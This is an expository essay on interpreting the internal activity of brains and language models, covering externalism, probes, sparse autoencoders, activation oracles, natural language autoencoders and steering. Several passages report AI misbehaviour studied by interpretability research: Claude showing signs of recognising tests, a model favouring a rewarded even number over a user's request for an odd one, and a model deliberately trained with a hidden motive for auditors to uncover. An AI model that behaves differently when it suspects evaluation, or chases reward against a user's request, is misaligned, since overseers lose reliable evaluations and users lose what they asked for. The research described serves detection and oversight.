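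The philosopher Tyler Burge extended the argument to the way other people use words. In Rainey's version, Donald's doctor tells him he has gout. Donald thinks gout is not a kind of arthritis, so he believes he does not have arthritis. He is wrong, because doctors count gout as arthritis. In a community where "arthritis" excluded gout, a man with exactly the same brain would be right.

The best reply to the externalist objection is that someone decoding thoughts may also use the thinker's history and surroundings. Existing decoders depend on them, because researchers supply the training labels from their own world. Scientists on Twin Earth would train their decoders on the other metal and would label the double's thoughts correctly. Externalism therefore refutes the claim that neural activity alone determines what a thought is about, but activity and history together might still do so. Externalism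 would be a serious obstacle for someone who had a complete recording of a brain and no idea where it came from.

Another reply is that the two women's thoughts also share something, called narrow content, that depends only on what is inside the head. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a reader can usually replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here" and lose little of the explanation. Both women would reach for their rings for the same reasons. Some externalists deny that narrow content exists, partly because the meanings of words such as "liquid" may also depend on the surroundings.

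### Externalism and neural privacy

Rainey applies externalism to the campaign for "neurorights", new legal rights to protect people from technology that reads minds. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect neural data. Rainey argues that reading a mind would require the brain to be sufficient for identifying what someone is thinking, which it isn't if externalism is even partly true. Decoders predict mental states from data, much as other systems predict people's health or preferences. Rainey concludes that neurorights justified by a fear of mind reading rest on a mistake, and that regulating brain data would be a better response. Rainey's main worry is that others will trust a decoder's prediction over the person's own account of what they think.

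Rainey is right that predictions can be wrong and that people may trust them too much, but the argument from externalism gives much weaker support to the claim that mental privacy is safe. The words in a diary also get their meaning from the world and from other speakers, yet someone who opens the diary can still read it. Rainey replies that words are on the page, whereas it is unclear whether mental content is in the brain in the same way. That difference would matter little to an employee whose employer could predict, with 95 percent accuracy, that they were planning to resign. Rainey accepts that such predictions can be intrusive, so the disagreement with supporters of neurorights is mostly about which laws would help.

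### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Identifying a concept, such as Darwin's concept of marriage, does not reveal what the thinker believes or wants. Chalmers calls finding that out "propositional interpretability". A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside". A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or supposing it for the sake of argument. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in an AI system, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know it represents that an earthquake has occurred, we still need to know whether it believes this or has it as a goal.

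David Lewis posed a similar problem about people in 1974. He imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man named Karl, and asked how we could work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Nobody has that much information about a person, but Chalmers points out that researchers come close for an AI system. He proposes that they try to build a "thought logger", which would list a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record a goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move gives it an 80 percent chance of winning, and then a goal of making that move.

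The logger could work out how the active concepts fit together by building on a promising method by Feng and colleagues (2024) that Chalmers describes. The method uses separate probes to find names and countries in a language model's activity, and another probe to find which name goes with which country. It can identify facts such as Greg living in Italy, but only facts of the kinds that the researchers chose in advance.

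The logger would also have to distinguish beliefs from goals, and behaviour alone may not be enough. If an agent opens the left-hand door, it may think the prize is there and want it, or think the prize is behind the other door and want to avoid it. Probes help mainly with beliefs, because researchers can train a probe on statements they know to be true or false but have no similar list of a system's real goals.

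Many beliefs would not appear in the activity. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. Chalmers places such inactive beliefs in a network's weights and its current judgments in its activations. He also accepts that a system may have infinitely many beliefs, as Dennett's examples about salt suggest, in which case a log would have to leave most of them out.

Chalmers describes an experiment that resembles the one with Tom's brother. Researchers changed a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when it completed a sentence that began by saying Rome has a tower, it did not name the Eiffel Tower. The edit changed some of the answers that a real belief would affect but not others, so it is doubtful that the researchers had found and replaced a whole belief.

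Some critics object that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs. Chalmers avoids the dispute by using a weaker notion, under which even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have a goal of 70 degrees. This is reasonable for predicting what a system will do, but it leaves open whether the system thinks.

The thermostat also shows what would count as evidence of a goal. Its reading of 60 should change as the room warms, while its setting of 70 should stay the same and keep the heating on until the room reaches 70. Suppose a researcher finds a state in an AI agent that seems to mean "the door is open". If the agent sees that the door is closed, the state should disappear if it is a belief, but if it is a goal, it should persist and the agent should try to open the door.

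## Reading concepts from the activity of artificial networks

Chalmers's thought logger would first have to find the concepts in a network's activity. There are three main ways to do this, and they differ in how much researchers must supply in advance. To train a probe, researchers need labelled examples of the concept they want to find. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but someone then has to work out what each of its features means. The newest methods train a language model to describe activity in words, and some need little more than the activity itself. All three look for patterns across many units, because even a network whose single neurons are readable may pass overlapping features from one layer to the next.

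### Probes

The simplest probe subtracts one average activity vector from another. Suppose a layer has three units and a researcher wants a direction for "dog".

| | Activity vectors | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two texts about dogs | (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 1) |
| Two other texts | (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0) | (1, 2, 1) |

The difference between the averages gives the direction (3, −1, 0). To test a new text, the researcher multiplies each entry of its activity vector by the matching entry of this direction and adds the results. The two averages score 11 and 1, so a sensible cut-off is 6, halfway between them. A text with the activity vector (4, 2, 5) scores 12 − 2 + 0 = 10, so the probe classifies it as being about dogs.

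A direction computed from dog stories will partly be a direction for parks if all the stories take place in parks. Researchers therefore try to compare texts that differ only in the concept. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction for "being tested" in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, computed by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a matched prompt that did not.

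Other probes learn their weights gradually from the labelled examples, and some have extra layers. A more flexible probe can more easily learn the task on its own. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network represents parts of speech. The activity usually makes it easy to tell which word the network is processing, so a flexible probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "ran" is a verb. It will then score well even if nothing in the network groups nouns together.

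In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this problem. The researcher gives each word the same random label wherever it appears, such as 1 for "dog", 2 for "ran" and 1 for "quickly". The researcher made these labels up, so the network can't be representing them, and a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang subtract the accuracy on random labels from the accuracy on real ones and call the difference selectivity. If a probe scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 93 percent on random labels, its selectivity is only 4 points, and memorisation could explain most of its success. A simpler probe that scores 96 and 70 percent has a selectivity of 26 points, which is much better evidence that the network groups words by part of speech.

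A control task won't reveal that a "dog" direction tracks parks instead of dogs. It also doesn't show that the network uses the information, as the experiments on verb tense and deceptive answers showed.

Probes can also stop working when the network they read is trained further. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes' accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still there, since an alignment map between the old and new activity vectors, which needed no labels, restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases.

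### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder tries to find a network's features without being told what they are. It assumes that each activity vector is a sum of a few features, as in superposition. In the standard version, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the autoencoder processes an activity vector x in two steps:

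z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step turns x into a long list z, with one number for each entry in the dictionary. W_enc is a table of learned weights, b_enc shifts each number up or down, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. The second step uses z to build x̂, a vector that should be close to x. W_dec holds one direction for each entry, and the autoencoder multiplies each direction by its number in z, then adds the results to a constant vector, b_dec.

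Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over many activity vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the copy, so minimizing it makes the copy more accurate. The second adds up the numbers in z, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is zero, there is no penalty for using many entries, and if it is very large, the autoencoder will set them all to zero. Each direction must have length 1, or training could reduce the second term without changing the copy by halving the numbers in z and doubling the lengths of the directions.

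Minimising this loss doesn't always produce the right features. In the earlier example, two neurons held feature A at (1, 0) and feature B at (−0.5, 0.87), so the activity vector is (0.5, 0.87) when both features are present. With λ = 0.1, a dictionary with separate entries for A and B can copy this vector perfectly, with a loss of 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2. A dictionary with a single entry for "A and B together" can also copy it perfectly, with a loss of only 0.1. If A and B nearly always occur together, training will tend to merge them into one entry.

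The penalty also makes the numbers in z slightly too small. If A alone is present, the sum of the reconstruction error and the penalty is lowest when A's entry is 0.95 instead of 1. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest few numbers in z.

As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the training does not reward features for being understandable to people. Researchers have to label the features afterwards, usually by the method OpenAI used for neurons in 2023: a language model writes a label, and researchers test how well the label predicts a feature's activity. A label can pass this test even if it describes something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to.

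In 2023 *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, applied sparse autoencoders to small language models, as did a separate team at Anthropic. The features they found included ones for DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI scaled it up to GPT-4. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Many researchers hoped the method would eventually identify every feature in a model, which might let them check that the model would never lie.

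### Evidence against a single true dictionary

That hope depends on a network having one correct list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if their encoder weights and their directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42 percent of their 32,768 entries for a layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, and 30 percent of their 131,072 entries for a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B.

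Some of the other entries were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its activity well, but the entry paired with it in the other dictionary had an unrelated meaning. Even after nine runs, about 35 percent of the entries in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the others. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

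Untrained networks can also yield readable features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activity. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the features' labels predicted their activity about as well as in the trained network. This is probably because a random network still turns the same word into similar activity each time, which preserves some of the text's structure. When the team gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the labels did little better than chance.

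In the random networks, the features mostly responded to one or a few words, whereas in the trained networks they became less tied to particular words in later layers. A feature that responds to "dog", "spaniel" and "man's best friend" is therefore better evidence of a learned concept than one that responds only to "dog", even if both have equally accurate labels.

Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised parts of the autoencoder. They fixed these parts at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest on activity from a real language model. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's facts, while normal ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. One version was only partly random, because each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point, enough to give it an overlap of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Still,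 if restricted and fully trained autoencoders get nearly the same scores on the usual tests, a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

Some features may not be single directions. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Each day is about 51 degrees from the next, so going two days forward from Saturday means turning about 103 degrees, to Monday. An autoencoder has to represent the circle with separate directions, perhaps one for each day, and no single entry would show that Monday follows Sunday. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different runs may divide such shapes differently, which could explain some of the disagreement between runs.

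### A new case for stable features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest recent argument for a single dictionary in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activity vector is a sum of at most K features, that these features can be recovered from the vector, and that they occur in every combination. They prove that any smaller dictionary that still describes every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries.

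They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. That person could save effort by inventing the word "sidewalktree", but would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. This is a good answer to the problem of merged features, as long as the features sometimes occur apart.

If the theory is right, small dictionaries should contain the most common features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, using dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features. Some broad features split into narrower ones as the dictionary grew, but reappeared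 in the largest dictionaries.

These results partly agree with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also found that the entries active most often tended to appear in all nine runs, while the rarest appeared in only one. However, many entries found in only one run were also active fairly often, which the theory explains less well. The proof also assumes that features are directions, so it doesn't cover the circle of weekdays. The evidence suggests that a set of common features is stable across runs, while many other features depend on the training run, so it is worth checking that a feature appears in several runs before relying on it.

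### Activation oracles

Even a perfect dictionary would leave the researcher with thousands of features to interpret. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activity. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They record activity vectors from the original, then give the copy a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" preceded by a placeholder token for each vector. At each placeholder, they change the copy's own activity vector h to

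h_new = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖,

where v is the recorded vector. This gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can read vectors from different layers.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about hidden instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, or requests for the words just before or after the recorded activity.

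The oracle may solve these tasks by text inversion, which means working out what the text said and answering from that, without revealing how the model processed it. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Given activity from prompts that didn't contain the word, the oracle named it 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activity. In another test, they trained models on biographies of 100 invented people and gave the oracle only the activity for a person's name. It answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" correctly about 14 percent of the time for open models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5.

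Oracles' wrong answers often sound confident. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by 10 percent. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, the oracle produced a false explanation about memorable brand names. Such errors are hard to notice because an oracle can use details in the question to produce a plausible answer.

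*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reduced these problems with better training questions. A language model split the original model's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The resulting oracles gave less vague answers and made up less.

The team also recommend asking a question ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight replies agree. On a secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 47 to 94 percent, but only 19 percent of cases produced an accepted answer. Extra training on narrow tasks did not make the oracles better than simple linear probes, so a probe is probably the better choice for anyone who has labelled examples.

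### Natural language autoencoders

No one has correct descriptions for most of the activity inside a network. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe this activity without being given correct descriptions. Each autoencoder uses two additional copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor.

1. The original model reads a text, and the researcher records one activity vector h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
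2. The verbaliser receives h in place of a word and writes a description of it in four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ.
4. The verbaliser receives the reward −‖h − ĥ‖², and the reconstructor adjusts its weights to bring ĥ closer to h.

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from one description, the reward is −(0.04 + 0.04) = −0.08. If it produces (1, 0) from another, the reward is −(0.16 + 0.64) = −0.8. Training makes descriptions like the first more likely.

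At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activity vector in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read each text and imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in it. In later training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's wording close to the style it had learned from these summaries. Without the initial training, some early versions drifted into garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

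To measure the quality of reconstruction, the team used the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activity vector. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The score was 0.3 to 0.4 after the supervised training and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end, so between 20 and 40 percent of the variation still didn't survive being put into words.

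### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

The team then tested whether the descriptions matched anything the model used. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally followed this with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activity at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme.

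They edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two vectors, and the difference between them, Δ, gave a direction from rabbit to mouse. They added this to the model's activity at the line break:

h_new = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activity vector with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, although this did work on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

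Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the change might just have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment partly addresses this objection. The model had been told that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. When researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting direction, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. A representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain answers, would respond in the same way.

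The edit also tests only the part of the description that changes. A false claim that appears in both versions mostly cancels out when the researcher subtracts one vector from the other. The rabbit description contained several false claims, including a quotation about a "white jacket" that was not in the prompt.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders often contain invented details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in their descriptions. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the names Kristopher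 Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

These figures probably overstate the problem. The judge had only the text up to the point of the recording, so it might have marked "rabbit" as unsupported in the description of the couplet, although that was the description's most useful word. The descriptions also contained plenty of real information, since a reader given only a description could pick the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

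The training rewards a description for leading the reconstructor to the right vector, whether or not the description is true. If the reconstructor produces almost the same vector for any Korean king, a description that names the wrong king will earn almost as much reward as one that names the right king.

Two experiments suggest that this happens often. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a reconstructor to compare descriptions with the original activity. The reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the unaltered description higher only 60 percent of the time (35 cases, standard error 6.7 points), which is barely distinguishable from the 50 percent expected by chance.

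Dingeto changed one claim at a time in another autoencoder's descriptions and found that only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, because a similar check detected a topic that was definitely in the activity only 28 percent of the time. Rewording the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding the content words ruined it, so the reconstruction seems to depend on the general topic.

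More training may not reduce the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed about the same during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved.

True information can also go unrewarded. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activity vector is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. A description that correctly says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But the reconstructor must still guess left or right, so its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2, the same as with no description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activity vector, from which it must remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal"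 shows that it came from "right". In three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made a more direct change. Near the end of training, they had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, presumably because vague claims are less likely to be false. They also gave the verbaliser activity from 28 layers and from earlier words, which improved several scores. But with longer training, the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

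Checking claims against the text can't establish what the model believes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude suspected a test on 26 percent of problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce these signs, and adding the direction for "being tested" increased them. This is good evidence that the descriptions track some real difference in the activity. But Šekrst and Geld argue that the model might be representing only that a prompt looks artificial, in which case the descriptions would assign the wrong content to a real state.

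### Choosing between the methods

| | What the researcher supplies | What it can discover | What it can miss | How an error would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples | Whether activity carries a chosen concept | Anything nobody thought to label | Wrong answers on new examples, or high accuracy on a control task |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activity, then labels for the features | Unexpected features | Rare, curved or merged features | A feature that is missing from other runs, or a label that predicts its activity badly |
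| Activation oracle | Training questions with answers, then a new question | Answers to open questions | Anything the question does not ask about | Answers that change with the wording or from one attempt to the next |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activity and some initial summaries | Unexpected themes and how they fit together | Details that matter little for reconstruction | Claims that the text contradicts; errors about the model's own reasoning may not show |

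The methods that need the least guidance make the errors that are hardest to detect, so they are most useful for suggesting ideas that researchers can test in other ways. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of the model's internal activity mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the prompt gave any obvious clue. Nobody would have thought to train a probe for this. The descriptions led researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired English prompts with replies in other languages.

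In a harder test, AI investigators had to work out the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, they succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3 percent without one, even with other tools. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activity vector, whereas a probe needs only a weighted sum. A researcher who discovers a concept in a few descriptions could therefore train a probe to look for it in millions of conversations.

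## Experiments that change activity to test what it represents

Probes, dictionaries and written descriptions can show that activity carries information about a concept. To find out whether the system uses that information, a researcher has to change the activity and see what happens. If someone pushes a car's fuel needle to zero by hand, the engine keeps running, but the driver starts looking for a petrol station. The false reading misleads the driver, who uses the needle as a sign of how much fuel is left, but the engine doesn't use the needle at all. Someone who only watched the car might think the needle controls the engine, because the engine always dies soon after the needle reaches zero.

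### Motion cells in monkeys

In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome ran a similar experiment on area V5/MT in monkeys, a brain region that specialises in motion. The monkeys watched a cloud of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, then looked at one of two lights to report which of two opposite directions the dots had moved in. Neighbouring cells in this area respond most to the same direction, so a weak current from a fine electrode mostly excites cells tuned to that direction. The team first recorded from each site to find its preferred direction, then stimulated it on a random half of the trials while the dots were on the screen.

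*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) reports the effects of stimulating 62 sites in three monkeys. Stimulation significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 sites, and at 29 of those it shifted choices towards the direction the cells preferred. At one site, the current had the same effect as making another 20 percent of the dots move in the preferred direction. If the cells there preferred up and 10 percent of the dots were moving down, the monkey would choose as if 10 percent were moving up.

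The current is unlikely to have pushed the monkey's eyes towards one light without changing what it saw, because the effect mostly disappeared when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated cells covered. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, found the same shift in choices. Stimulation also made choices of the preferred direction faster and choices of the opposite direction slower, as extra evidence for the preferred direction would. The spread of current to other cells seems to have been limited, because in one case Newsome and colleagues shifted a monkey's choices in opposite directions by stimulating two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart.

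A later study, *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, reports stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys. Many cells in this area also respond to depth, which was irrelevant to the task. In two of the monkeys, stimulation caused large shifts in judgments of direction at sites where the cells were insensitive to depth, and had little or no effect at sites where they were sensitive to it. Both kinds of site carried information about direction, so a decoder could have used either, but these two monkeys seem to have relied mostly on the sites insensitive to depth.

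The monkeys in these experiments could only choose between two answers, so the results don't show what they saw. *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* describes a way to investigate this. Researchers used light to activate about a cubic millimetre of a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, and trained the animal to report when this happened. A machine-learning system then distorted pictures until it found some the animal mistook for stimulation. Those pictures are a rough guide to what the stimulation looked like, though an animal might confuse two experiences that share only one striking feature.

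Researchers are also beginning to predict the effects of stimulation. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a computer model to guide the stimulation. Predicting an effect is a harder test of a model than explaining the effect afterwards, because the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

### Chosen cells in mice

Electrodes are less useful in the mouse visual cortex, where cells with different preferences sit side by side. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* describes how researchers instead alter the cells so that light makes them fire, then use a hologram to aim the light at chosen cells.

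Two teams used this method in 2019 with mice that had learned to lick when they saw one striped pattern and not when they saw another. Luis Carrillo-Reid and colleagues found that activating as few as two well-connected cells could set off the larger group that normally responded to the rewarded pattern, and the mice licked even though the screen was blank. James Marshel and colleagues activated groups of cells that responded more strongly to one pattern or the other, and the mice behaved as if they had seen that pattern.

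The mice might simply have felt something odd when stimulated and learned that it meant a reward. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* shows that mice trained to report stimulation can detect the activation of about 14 cells in the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers, and that they improve with practice. Such learning is a weaker explanation of Marshel's result, because the mice in that experiment had to respond differently to two groups of cells. But mice could also learn to tell two strange sensations apart, so the most informative trials are the first ones, before the mouse has been rewarded for responding to the stimulation.

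Another useful check is whether the artificial activity resembles natural activity. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, researchers trained a decoder only on mice's responses to stripes at four angles. The decoder could then classify the activity they produced by activating cells that shared a preferred angle while nothing was on the screen.

*Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* tested cells that respond to illusory contours, which are edges that seem to cross a gap but aren't there. In four mice, activating these cells with light evoked in other cells some of the activity that the illusion normally produces. Hebb's theory predicts that activating part of a pattern can bring back more of it in this way. Responding to an absent edge also looks like a natural case of misrepresentation, but these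 experiments tested the cells' effect on other cells, not on what the mice did.

### Memories and faces

In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues gave mice a false memory. They labelled cells in the hippocampus that were active while a mouse explored a harmless box. The next day they put the mouse in a different box and shocked it while using light to reactivate the labelled cells. When the mouse returned to the first box, it froze in fear, although it had never been shocked there. It froze less in a third, unfamiliar box.

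In the fear experiments that Geerse discusses, the cells might have represented a place, a threat or a command to freeze. In this experiment, the team labelled the cells before the mouse had any reason for fear, so the cells probably carried information about the first box. But they might have represented only its smell or its floor, and freezing does not show that the mouse remembered an event as a person would.

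People can describe what they experience during stimulation. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated the face-selective part of the fusiform gyrus in a patient who had electrodes implanted for epilepsy. The patient said the doctor's face had changed into someone else's, but reported nothing when the team only pretended to stimulate. In 2017 Gerwin Schalk and colleagues stimulated a similar area in another patient, who saw parts of a face on a box and on a ball.

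This helps with the earlier question of whether the area stands for "face" or for "face or socket", because the second patient was looking at a ball and reported a face, not a socket or some other round thing. However, the current may have spread to neighbouring areas, and the evidence comes from two people's reports. Those reports are also evidence only of how later parts of the brain interpreted the activity, which some theories would not count as its content.

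### Adding a concept to a language model

In an artificial network, researchers can add a direction v to an activity vector h:

h_new = h + εv,

where ε sets the strength. This is called steering. A positive ε strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. In the earlier example, the direction for "dog" was (3, −1, 0). Adding it to the average for texts about other things, (1, 2, 1), gives (4, 1, 1), the average for texts about dogs. If the direction carries the concept and the network uses it, the output should turn to dogs.

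In the best-known early example, from 2024, Anthropic held Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value. The model then mentioned the bridge constantly and, when asked about its physical form, answered that it was the bridge.

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, tested steering on a much larger scale and was published in *Science* in February 2026. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the researchers looked for 512 concepts of five kinds: fears, moods, fields of expertise, favourite places and personas. For "fear of marriage", they gave a model general statements such as "Life is what you make of it" and asked what it thought of them. Half of the prompts also told the model to speak as someone afraid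 of marriage. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two sets of prompts apart from the model's activity. At each layer, they found the direction that most affected the classifier's prediction, then added these directions to the model's activity while it answered new questions.

Steering can override explicit information in the prompt. When the team asked about the American football player Cam Newton and added the direction for Isaac Newton, the model described Cam Newton as an English mathematician born in 1646. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that steering also worked in Chinese and Hindi. This transfer from English is good evidence that the directions are not tied to particular English words, just as the cell that fired for both Halle Berry's picture and her written name was not tied to her face.

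It is less clear what these directions represent. Because the prompts told the model to play a role, the direction for "fear of marriage" may represent an instruction to sound like someone with that fear, rather than the fear itself. The model would give the same anxious answers in either case. A researcher could try to separate the two by testing whether the direction also appears when the model reads about a nervous groom without being told to play a role.

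Steering can also fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested the same 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which mark where the model's reply begins, and the result depended heavily on which of these tokens the activity was taken from.

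| Concepts | Successfully steered, using the first token | Using the third token, as in the *Science* study |
|---|---|---|
| Fears | 75% | 10% |
| Moods | 73% | 99% |
| All five kinds | 61% | 49% |

Choosing the token separately at each layer, based on its attention to the added instruction, raised the overall figure to 78 percent. Also changing the training labels and the choice of layers raised it to about 95 percent. Someone who used only the third token might have concluded that the model had no concept of most fears.

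A direction that works well for steering need not work well for detection. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found it surprising that their directions did both, since there is no obvious reason why a direction that separates English from Chinese sentences should also turn one into the other. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), directions from one fine-tuning method were unreliable for detecting concepts across 11 tasks. The deceptive-answer experiment found the opposite mismatch, in which a probe relied on features that the model mostly did not use.

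Researchers also need to show that an equally large push in a different direction would have had less effect. *Finding features in transformers* compared directions for three contrasts, such as English and Mandarin, with random directions and directions from sparse autoencoders. In three families of models, the contrast directions had a much stronger effect, while the random and autoencoder directions needed far larger pushes.

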